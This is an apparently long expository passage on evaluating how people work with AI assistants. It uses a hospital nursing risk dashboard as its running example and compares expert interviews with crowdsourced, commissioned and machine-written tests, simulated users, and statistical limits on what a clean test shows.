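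A design review is a better way to save money, because it can catch some bad designs before any nurse takes the test. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) sets out 14 rules of thumb for machines that share work with people. The rules cover detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, seeing other perspectives and coordinating. Jalaeian and colleagues drew them from 120 articles and revised them after eight practitioners had tried them on five designs. Another 13 practitioners then each rated two technologies on every rule, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), and explained each score.

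One rule is that a display should show current data in the context of past data and future expectations. A dashboard that shows only "low risk" breaks this rule, because the nurse can't see that the heart rate has been climbing for hours. Another rule is that technology should be no more assertive than it needs to be. The solid red bar in the nursing experiment probably broke that one.

A reviewer could find both faults in an afternoon, and fixing them before the test would save nurses' time. The practitioners' feedback helped make the rules clearer and more practical, but this doesn't show that highly rated designs mislead fewer people. Rayo says a technology that does well on the rules "probably still isn't quite ready" and needs testing with people.

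### Whether planted errors exaggerate harm

In several of these trials, researchers wrote the errors themselves and included more than an assistant would normally make. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing completely correct explanations with completely wrong ones may overstate the harm, since real output is usually more mixed.

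Results look milder when the test uses an AI system's real output. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* measured how trainee doctors' diagnoses changed when they saw an AI system's findings on children's X-rays. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. The doctors also missed 22% fewer fractures.

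The fracture study combines how often the AI was wrong with how often doctors followed its errors, while the mammography experiment measures only how often doctors followed them. A low rate of harm in ordinary use may mean that doctors catch the AI's errors or that it makes few. If it makes few, harm could rise quickly when the hospital starts treating patients for whom the AI works less well. Planting errors can help show which explanation is right, but the error rate in the test doesn't indicate the error rate on the ward.

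A model's errors can also impair people's judgement. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after the model gave a biased response, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The estimated odds ratio was about 46, with an interval from 6 to more than 5,800, so the direction of the effect is believable but its size is almost unknown.

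The builders will already report real and planted errors separately, so they can see whether the planted ones exaggerate the harm. If nurses follow 40% of the planted errors but only 15% of the real ones, the planted errors are too persuasive, and 15% is the figure to use in estimating harm from this dashboard.

### How the effect changes with use

A nurse may use the dashboard differently after a month with it. Some nurses will learn when it tends to be wrong, some will stop checking it, and others will start ignoring its alarms. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

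They define four effects, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose that, on the thirtieth night of a trial, nurses with different experience of the dashboard make these shares of right decisions:

| Experience of the dashboard | Right decisions on night 30 |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 80% |
| Has it tonight for the first time | 84% |
| Has had it every night | 78% |
| Had it every night until tonight | 74% |

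The *immediate effect*, here +4 points, compares nurses who have the dashboard for the first time with nurses who have never had it. The *habituation effect*, here −6, compares nurses who have had it all along with first-time users. Their sum, −2, is the *global effect* of having the dashboard every night rather than never. The *skilling effect* compares nurses who have just lost the dashboard with nurses who never had it. It is also −6, which would mean the nurses' own judgement had deteriorated. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy.

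In this example, a test of new users would favor a dashboard that makes nurses slightly worse within a month. Randomly choosing whether to show the label for each patient doesn't solve the problem, because a nurse who has come to depend on the label will also judge worse when it is hidden. The comparison then no longer shows how the nurse would have done without ever having the dashboard.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomly assigning some workers to have the assistant throughout and some never to have it, while the rest start or stop using it at different times. They call this a stepped double wedge design. It removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise, so it needs more people or a longer trial. The mathematics covers tools that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial, so it fits the dashboard better than a chatbot that its maker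 updates every few weeks.

With only 40 nurses, the builders can't estimate all four effects well. They could still give half of the nurses who use the dashboard several practice sessions over a month, and test the other half on their first day with it. Both halves should finish with a few scenarios with the dashboard switched off. If the practised nurses do worse on those than the nurses who never had it, the hospital should plan for nights when the dashboard fails.

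## How the method compares with crowdsourced, commissioned and machine-written tests

Interviews take many hours of nurses' time before anyone writes a scenario for the dashboard test. The builders could get scenarios sooner by paying a crowd of strangers, commissioning professionals or asking a language model to write them. A test of nurses working with the dashboard can use scenarios from interviews or any of these other sources, so the decision to run such a test is separate from the choice of source.

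### Crowdsourced tests

To crowdsource a test, a researcher posts a small job on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and anyone who qualifies can do it and earn a small fee. Researchers built many well-known tests of language understanding this way in the 2010s. In a typical job, a worker read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true if the original was, one that might be true and one that had to be false. An AI model then had to identify which of the three kinds each new sentence was.

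The workers fell into habits. One worker read about a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock for the sentence that had to be true, and that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family for the one that might be true. Vague counts and invented motives make the sentences easy to write, but they can also reveal the answer. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple program given only the workers' sentences, without the originals, did far better than it would have by always guessing the most common answer. The teamwork test had the same fault, since people could pass it without reading the situations.

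In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), Parrish, Huang and colleagues tried to correct such habits while the workers were still writing. Ninety-nine crowd workers in three groups wrote sentences for five weeks. One group had ordinary instructions. For the other two, linguists studied each week's sentences, banned words that gave away the answer and paid bonuses for avoiding other shortcuts. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

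Models scored about 5 percentage points lower on the sentences from the groups with linguists, which seemed to contain no more mistakes than the others. The chatroom made no measurable difference. Models trained on the linguists' material did no better on other tests, so removing the shortcuts made the items harder but didn't give the models a more general skill.

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) compares four ways to collect multiple-choice questions in a randomised trial. Asking workers to explain their questions did not, by itself, make them harder for models. Training workers, sending them feedback from experts and keeping only those whose work the experts approved did help. On questions with a unanimous answer, the gap between human and model scores was on average twice as large as with the ordinary method. Feedback from other crowd workers didn't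 have this effect.

Experts can therefore improve what a crowd writes, but the linguists were correcting faults visible in the sentences. A crowd worker who doesn't know that a heart rate should fall once pain relief works will write a case that never mentions it, and a nurse reviewing the case may not notice the omission.

Crowd workers may use a language model to write the test cases. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of crowd workers used one after the researchers had asked them not to. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports results from the same five-minute survey on two platforms. Checks flagged AI use by 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, and by 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet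 addresses, so they may not all have been separate people. The samples were small and no such check is exact, but chance can't explain a gap this wide. These people were answering a survey rather than writing test cases, but they would have the same reason to use AI for either. A builder who pays a crowd for human-written cases may therefore get machine-written ones, and pay more than if the builder had generated them directly.

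### Commissioned tests

The best-known commissioned tests of 2025 and 2026 are based mostly on work that professionals have already done, which makes them much more realistic than crowdsourced tests.

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, and screened them with a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, any files it needs and a finished product, all modelled on the expert's own work. People reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks at least three times, and five times on average. To score a model, experts in the occupation compare its product with a professional's without being told which is which. They could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its name. In October 2025 the best model, Claude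 Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional on 47.6% of the 220 public tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects. The researchers bought past work from freelancers, with the brief and files, for an average of $41 a project. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from elsewhere and kept 240. On average, these had taken a person 29 hours and cost $633. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. In October 2025, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

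Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both fail nearly everything. The figure therefore shows little about how well evaluators agree on good work. Agreement on good work matters far more now that the best agent passes on 41% of projects. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

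*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with more elaborate checks, led from the University of California, Berkeley. Experts submit past projects that took them days or weeks, and reviewers accept them or send them back for revision. Engineers turn the accepted projects into tasks that run on a virtual computer, and try them out. A committee of experts then checks that the reference answer is right and that the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient. Scripts do most of the scoring. In many tasks, the work must meet a certain condition to score anything. For example, instructions for a cutting machine get zero if the tool would collide with something.

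By June 2026, Agents' Last Exam had 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, although 323 had not yet had their final check. The best combination of model and software, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the tasks the researchers ran and none of the 38 hardest. Newer models would probably do better.

Test builders can also stage the work. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), the builders put industry professionals into teams, gave them roles such as partner or associate, and had them carry out a project. Bankers, consultants and lawyers then wrote the benchmark's 480 tasks, which are set in 33 of these invented workplaces. The workplaces supply some of the clutter that surrounds real work, which a single request lacks.

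All these tests favour work that produces something that can be scored. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively, but they accept the task of reproducing an existing game. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive tacit knowledge, which experts have trouble putting into words. These exclusions make scoring easier, but they rule out much of a night nurse's work.

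GDPval's instructions also make its tasks easier by telling the model where to find the data and how to approach the work. Graders judged 89% of the tasks to be well specified. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their length, so that the model had to work these things out itself, GPT-5 did worse. Hua and colleagues similarly point out that if a benchmark supplies the right documents, its score shows less about whether the AI could have found them.

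### What a score for finished work leaves unknown

A score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is good evidence that an AI agent can replace a freelancer on many projects. The score doesn't measure how well a freelancer would do with the agent's help. Someone who receives 100 AI-made projects, of which 41 are acceptable, still has to identify the acceptable ones.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate what this checking costs. Suppose an expert asks a model for the work, reviews the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

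$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the expert's reviewing time, $w$ is the share of the model's products that are good enough, and $H$ is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average the experts needed 404 minutes alone and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and produced good enough work 39% of the time, so

$$T \approx 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

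GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but the two together would be only 1.12 times as fast as the expert alone. Better models will have improved that figure. The calculation also assumes that the expert recognises every bad product, and the participants in the nursing experiment did not reliably recognise bad predictions. Experts who graded the severity of GPT-5's failures for OpenAI rated about 3% of them as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The calculation leaves out catastrophic products that the expert accepts, and only a test of the expert and model together can measure how often that happens.

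### Machine-written cases and simulated users

A language model can write hundreds of cases in a day. Workers in the study by Mertens and colleagues found GPT-5's cases realistic, but the cases included all the information the reader needed. A model writing about a deteriorating patient will probably draw on published descriptions, and the textbooks in Militello's study of neonatal nurses typically didn't separate early signs from late ones. The most likely error is a patient who is too typical. The builders could detect this by comparing how experienced and newly qualified nurses do on the model's cases.

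Models can also play the user. In τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, a model acts as a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, succeeding 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one.

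The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might say only that they need help with a return. Only 1% of the messages from one model, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. People were also more likely to complain. If a simulated nurse tested a chatbot version of the dashboard, it would probably mention the morphine, the eased pain and the rising heart rate in its first message. The chatbot would then get credit for an answer it might not have given a busy nurse.

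More capable models did not reliably behave more like people. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a model to act more like the people in their study, some of its behaviors improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. The trial had only 50 tasks, so better instructions might still work. The study is also a limited guide to how real customers behave, because its participants were playing a role and mostly came from one English-speaking US population.

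An average can hide how far simulated users are from real ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. At these levels, an agent had succeeded with a simulated user in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five attempts, which averages 50%. With people in the United States, the agent's average was 45.2%, which looks close. The researchers also measured the gap at each level:

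$$E = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the conversations with people. The result was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%.

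Luck may explain part of the difference on the hardest tasks. The simulated success rate came from the same five attempts that were used to sort the tasks by difficulty, and a task with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five about one time in six. Luck is less likely to explain the differences between groups of people. On the same tasks, the gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the user also raised the same agent's score on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

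### The Oxford trial

A trial led by the University of Oxford provides the clearest comparison of these shortcuts with real users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and name any conditions that might be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or trusted website.

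| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right level of care about as often as people with one. Those without a model were better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

The conversations show where information was lost between people and models. Models tested alone received the whole description, but in conversation they depended on what people told them, and they mentioned a relevant condition only 66–73% of the time. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message left out important information. Even when a model named a relevant condition, people often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about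 a third of these were right, so people had to choose among them without the knowledge to do so.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored over 80% while the people using it scored under 20%.

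Simulated patients' results were not much better as a guide to real people's. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and in most scenarios they chose the right level of care either every time or never. The line relating the two groups' scores would have a slope of 1 if each extra point for simulated patients meant an extra point for real people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios for each model, but they give no reason to rely on simulated patients.

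The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so the gap could be smaller today. The trial also provides no evidence for interviewing experts, because doctors wrote the scenarios with the help of official guidance. It combined commissioned cases with testing on people. It does weaken the argument that testing on people is too expensive, at least for products aimed at the public, because the participants cost £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

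### Cost and speed

The main cost of building tests from interviews is people's time. On the sepsis project's figures, an incident account takes about 1.2 hours of an expert's time, and two interviewers would add nearly 2.5 hours. If coding, checking and writing take another 4 hours, and ten nurses each spend ten minutes judging the finished scenario, the total is about 9.4 hours, or $470 at $50 an hour. It would be higher if the builders had to discard some accounts.

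In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, a worker who did 70 writing jobs in the first week would earn about $81, or 39 cents a sentence. Mazeika and colleagues paid roughly $100 for each freelance project they kept, not including the cost of review. A commissioned test may cost more to score than to build. GDPval's graders made nine comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of experts' time. Agents' Last Exam is much cheaper to score because it uses scripts, and running a leading model on one task costs $3–10 on average.

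In the table below, the entries for speed and for the cost of synthetic cases are rough estimates.

| | Expert interviews | Crowdsourced | Commissioned | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of cases** | Difficult events that experts handled | Short items by people who may not know the work | Professionals' past or staged projects | A model's general knowledge |
| **Realism** | High for cues and doubt, if records support the account | Low for specialist work | High for the product, lower for the conditions of work | Plausible but often too tidy |
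| **Coverage** | A few decisions in one job | Wide for everyday knowledge | Wide for computer work with a checkable result | As wide as the builders request, with unknown gaps |
| **Speed** | Months | Days or weeks | Months | Hours or days |
| **Cost per case** | About $500 | Under $1 for a sentence | About $100 for a past freelance project, plus review | Pennies, plus any expert review |
| **Ease of refreshing** | Hard, because it takes new interviews | Easy | Moderate, if the builders keep tasks in reserve | Very easy |

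### No direct comparison

No trial appears to have compared a test built from expert interviews with a crowdsourced, commissioned or machine-written test of the same work. The case for interviews therefore depends on indirect evidence, which is stronger against some alternatives than others.

For specialist work, the case for interviewing experts rather than crowdsourcing is fairly strong, since crowd workers needed experts' feedback to write harder questions even for ordinary language items. The results for simulated users are a good reason not to replace nurses with models in a joint test, but they don't rule out using a model to write good cases for real nurses to judge.

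Of the three alternatives, commissioning has the weakest evidence against it. Situational judgement tests predicted job performance better when their builders had studied the job first, but that study may not have included long interviews. GDPval's professionals were rarely asked for the kind of case the dashboard test needs, and some of them might write it well. They would plausibly leave out the decisive cue or state it too plainly, but this is untested.

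A small trial could test whether interviewing experts produces better cases than having experts or a language model write them. The builders could randomly choose 15 of 30 experienced nurses for two-hour interviews and have the other 15 spend two hours writing cases. A language model could write a third set. Editors who didn't know where each case came from would put them all in the same format, and a new group of nurses, some expert and some newly qualified, would judge them. If interviews work better, the cases they produce should separate the experts from the beginners better than the other cases do. The builders should also count the interviewers' and analysts' hours, because nurses given that much extra time might write better cases.

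### Mixed designs

Test builders can combine sources. The Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam already collect real past projects, so an hour-long interview about each project could add what the finished files don't show, such as the expert's doubts and the tempting options they rejected.

*LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, combines automation with experts' judgement. In the part where AI agents turn visual designs into working code, an automated process gathers candidate designs and extracts their structure, and experts choose among them. Four experienced engineers wrote the guidance for the agents and the rubrics for scoring them. Their criteria had to refer to things a marker could observe in the record or the finished product.

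For the dashboard, the builders could start with 20 scenarios from interviews and have a model write four variants of each. One variant might move the morphine to three o'clock, and another might make the heart rate fall. The model could also write charts for the seven other patients, which must be believable but don't contain the decisive cue. A nurse who didn't know the intended answer would then judge every variant. Reviewing the 80 variants at ten minutes each would take about 13 hours, while collecting 80 more accounts by interview would take up to 98 hours.

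The review is essential because a model can easily write a case that is impossible or too easy. If it moves the morphine dose to a later time but not the pain relief that follows it, the patient's pain eases before the drug is given. It may also add a note that the heart rate is "unexpectedly high", which points out something the assistant being tested should notice itself. Reviewers should look for both faults, and reject a variant if they can't tell whether the right decision has changed.

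A hundred scenarios made this way are worth fewer than a hundred separate ones, because a nurse who understands one version will probably understand the others. If $n$ is the number of scenarios, $m$ is the number of versions of each case and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on versions of the same case, the equivalent number of independent scenarios is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

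If 100 scenarios are made from five versions each of 20 cases, and results for versions of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 33 independent scenarios. That is a useful gain over 20, but the variants can't add a kind of patient that none of the nurses described.

A mixed design can also include simulated users. Zhou and colleagues suggest using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. The dashboard's builders could use simulated nurses to find broken charts and confusing instructions, and save the real nurses' time for measuring whether the dashboard misleads them.

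## Which failures expert interviews miss

The interviews supply cases that nurses found difficult, but the dashboard may make its worst errors on other patients. The argument runs like this:

1. Interviewers ask experts for difficult cases, so the scenarios written from them are difficult for people.
2. A case is difficult for a nurse when the signs are faint, when a wrong explanation is tempting, or when too many other patients need watching.
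3. A risk algorithm goes wrong for different reasons, such as a loose sensor, a missing blood result or a kind of patient who was rare in its training data.
4. Some of its errors will therefore concern patients whom any nurse would judge correctly.
5. A test made only of nurses' difficult cases leaves those errors out, however dangerous they are.

The nursing experiment provides some evidence for the fourth step. Morey, Rayo and Woods say in AI Frontiers that the algorithm struggled with cases that unaided nurses handled with ease. Neither the algorithm nor the nurses were better in every case, according to Ohio State University. But the experiment used only one algorithm and ten patients, so it can't show how common such errors are.

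A nurse may not catch errors on easy cases, because many of those cases are easy only for a nurse who goes and looks. Suppose a sensor has slipped off a patient's finger and the dashboard keeps using the last good reading. The man is grey and short of breath, which any nurse at the bedside would notice in seconds. But the nurse is at the desk, choosing whom to visit from a screen that lists him as "low risk".

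Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested several families of language models for a 2024 paper in *Nature* and found that questions people considered harder were generally harder for the models too. But even the strongest models got some of the easiest questions wrong, so users could not safely skip checking answers at any level of difficulty.

Both findings can be true of the dashboard. In the earlier example, 105 of every 1,000 labels were misleading. Suppose 30 of those are for the 100 patients nurses find hardest, and 75 are for the other 900. The label is then misleading for 30% of the hardest patients and about 8% of the rest, so the hard cases are a good place to look for errors. But 71% of the errors (75 of 105) involve patients no nurse would think to mention in an interview about difficult cases.

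### A new tool changes the work

Past cases come from work done before experts had the assistant. David Woods and Sidney Dekker described this difficulty in 2000 as the envisioned-world problem. *Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) defines it as the construction of future technology for work that does not yet exist.

Woods and Dekker gave four reasons why people's ideas about such work are unreliable, and all four apply to the dashboard. First, people imagine different futures. A manager may expect fewer staff, while a nurse expects more time with each patient. Second, their plans are vague about details, such as who answers an alarm when it conflicts with the dashboard. Third, they often ignore research on similar changes elsewhere. Fourth, they are too confident that the tool will have the effects they intend and no others.

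In the invented interview, the nurse noticed the climbing heart rate when she went back to see whether the morphine had worked. If nurses use the dashboard to choose whom to visit, that return visit may never happen. The hospital may also give each nurse 12 patients instead of eight, because the dashboard is supposed to monitor them. A scenario based on the old ward would then test a skill that nurses no longer get to use, and miss the new problem of a patient whom nobody has seen for three hours. Morey, Rayo and Woods likewise argue in AI Frontiers that a new tool can make the hard parts of a job easy and the easy parts hard.

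Militello reports that critics raised this objection early on, saying that cognitive task analysis could only help people understand current operations because it relies on interviews about past events. She responds with integrated cognitive analysis, which combines the interviews with other engineering methods. She and her colleagues developed it when the US Army asked how many crew members its future helicopters would need. *Envisioning User Requirements for First-of-a-Kind Future Rotorcraft*, by Sushereba, Militello and colleagues, describes the challenge of setting requirements for a new family of aircraft that no pilot had yet flown.

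The method has six activities, according to Ernst, Militello and Roth. The table shows what each might involve for the dashboard.

| Activity | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Represent the envisioned world | Describe a night with 12 patients per nurse and no fixed rounds |
| Identify cognitive requirements | Use interviews to find what nurses must notice and decide |
| Identify the demands of the envisioned world | Ask what becomes harder, such as noticing a patient the screen ranks last |
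| Explore interdependencies | Work out who or what takes over when the dashboard or the nurse fails |
| Model and simulate | Run the night many times with different staffing and numbers of alarms |
| Analyse the tradespace | Compare the options, such as saving a nurse's salary or keeping the rounds |

The first three activities produce designs and the last three refine them. Militello explains that the methods make up for each other's weaknesses. Simulations tend to oversimplify because they use whatever data is easy to get, and interviews add the complications of real work. Interviewers often have trouble saying what their findings mean for a whole system, and formal analysis of the work helps them do so.

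Militello says the method has worked in two settings. In a nine-month project for the Army, it led to a warning that complex attack and reconnaissance missions would need a full crew, although predictable missions such as resupply could probably use smaller crews. NASA later used it to make crewing recommendations for missions to Mars. These are reasonable uses and show that the method can produce advice, but they don't show that the advice is right. The case study by Ernst and colleagues concerns the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, which the Army cancelled in 2024 before it entered service, and nobody has yet flown to Mars. Militello also acknowledges that the method is labour-intensive.

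The dashboard's builders have an easier task, because other hospitals may already use a similar tool. Nurses who have used one for a year can describe real incidents from the kind of ward the builders need to imagine. If no such hospital exists, the builders could ask their own nurses to work through a simulated night under the planned staffing, then interview them about what went wrong.

### How well people predict a model's errors

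Asking experts where an assistant will fail works only if they can predict it. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested a similar ability in 2024. They showed people whether a language model had answered one question correctly, then asked how likely it was to answer another correctly. They collected about 19,000 such judgements on 79 kinds of task.

People drew these conclusions in consistent ways, much as they would about another person. Someone who can solve a hard algebra problem can usually do simple sums, but language models broke this kind of pattern often enough to cause trouble. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would have trusted them with, because a strong model's good answers led people to rely on it for questions it would get wrong.

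In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people also misjudge answers they can read in full. Participants overestimated how often language models answered test questions correctly, and longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers more accurate. Prunty and colleagues argue that such intuitions fail because AI systems have "jagged" abilities, far beyond any person's in some respects and surprisingly weak in others. A hospital can't assume that a model able to pass a medical exam can also read a chart and remember an instruction, as it can with any nurse it hires.

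The models in the older experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors on easy questions. But a nurse who sees fewer errors also gets less practice at predicting them. These experiments used general test questions, so it is less clear how well people predict errors in their own line of work. A nurse who has used one dashboard for a year might know its weaknesses well. The builders could test this by showing nurses 40 charts, half of which the dashboard got wrong, and asking them which half.

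Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with systematic failures is much easier to use safely than a stronger one with unpredictable failures. If the dashboard nearly always misses slow changes but little else, the hospital can tell nurses to check trends themselves. If it instead makes half as many errors but with no pattern, nurses have to check every patient.

### Imagining failures in advance

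Gary Klein also devised the premortem, in which a project leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly, and everyone writes down why. For the dashboard, the leader might say, "It is a year from now, and a patient has died while the screen showed low risk. What happened?" The exercise lets people criticise a plan without seeming disloyal.

Klein has cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The experiment examined the explanations people produced but didn't test whether they were right. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than listing pros and cons did. That helps against the overconfidence that Woods and Dekker described, but a team that has lost confidence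 in a plan can still fail to foresee what will go wrong.

Hospitals more often use failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the steps in a process and the ways each step could fail, then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three scores and ranks the failures by the result. This ranking can put the wrong failure first. A fatal error that scores 10 for severity and 2 for each of the others gets 40, while a moderate nuisance that scores 4 on all three gets 64.

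Experts' lists of failures are not very reliable. In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two groups of hospital staff analyse the same process, the use of two antibiotics. Only about 17% of the failures they identified appeared on both groups' lists.

That overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both groups missed. Suppose the two lists are equally long and contain 100 different failures between them, 17 of them shared. Each list then has about 58. If the groups searched independently and every failure was equally easy to think of, the second group should have found the same fraction of the first group's failures as of all failures. That fraction is 17 ÷ 58, or about 29%, so the total is about 58 ÷ 0.29, or 200, and the two groups together missed about half. But some failures are more obvious than others, and both groups will tend to find those, so the real total is probably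 higher.

Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, criticizes standard risk analysis more broadly for directing attention to what people already know and can support with evidence, and so away from extreme or novel events. A premortem is less restrictive, but it still depends on what the participants can imagine. Since it takes only about an hour, the builders may as well run several with different groups, including the engineers who know how the algorithm handles a missing reading. They should treat the results as extra scenarios to try, not as a complete list of what could go wrong.

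### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose nurses use the dashboard on 30 cases and make no serious mistake. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an assistant makes no serious mistakes in a test of 30 cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious mistakes is still about 10%. With 300 cases, the bound is about 1%. If false reassurances occur in 5 of every 1,000 cases, the builders would need about 600 cases without a failure to bring the bound down to that rate. A test of 300 randomly chosen patients would include no false reassurance about 22% of the time ($0.995^{300}$).

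The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of the work, but interviews provide the cases that experts remember. The bound may be too high for ordinary nights if those cases are harder than average, but far too low if the assistant fails on cases that experts don't remember. The calculation also assumes that the markers recognise every failure, that neither the assistant nor the ward changes after the test, and that the cases are independent. The 100 scenarios made from five versions each of 20 cases were equivalent to about 33 independent ones, so a clean result on all 100 gives a bound of about 9%, not 3%.

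### Kinds of incident nobody has described

A related calculation estimates how much of the future the interviews have covered. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose the builders have 23 incident accounts, as many as the sepsis team collected. They sort the accounts into kinds, such as "slow deterioration hidden by pain", and find nine kinds that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

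$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of incidents}} = \frac{9}{23} \approx 39\%$$

For 14 of the 23 accounts, the other 22 would have prepared the builders for the incident described. The remaining nine are the only accounts of their kind, so the others would not have prepared the builders for them. If future incidents resemble the ones collected, about 39% of them will be of a kind that none of the 23 accounts describes.

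The estimate is very rough because there are so few accounts. If four other kinds appeared exactly twice, the 95% margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way, giving a range of 8% to 70%. The estimate also depends on how finely the builders divide the kinds. If they treat every patient as unique, each of the 23 accounts is the only one of its kind and the estimate is 100%. They should settle the categories before counting, and group cases that involve the same cue and decision.

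As with the failure rate, the estimate assumes that the accounts are independent and come from the same source as future incidents. If interviewers asked for unusual stories, the estimate will be too high for ordinary incidents. It will be too low if nurses never learned about some incidents, or if the dashboard creates new ones. The builders can still use it to decide when to stop interviewing for this ward. If another 20 interviews produce mostly familiar kinds of incidents, further interviews are unlikely to add much, and the money would be better spent looking for failures some other way.

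### Agents that act on their own

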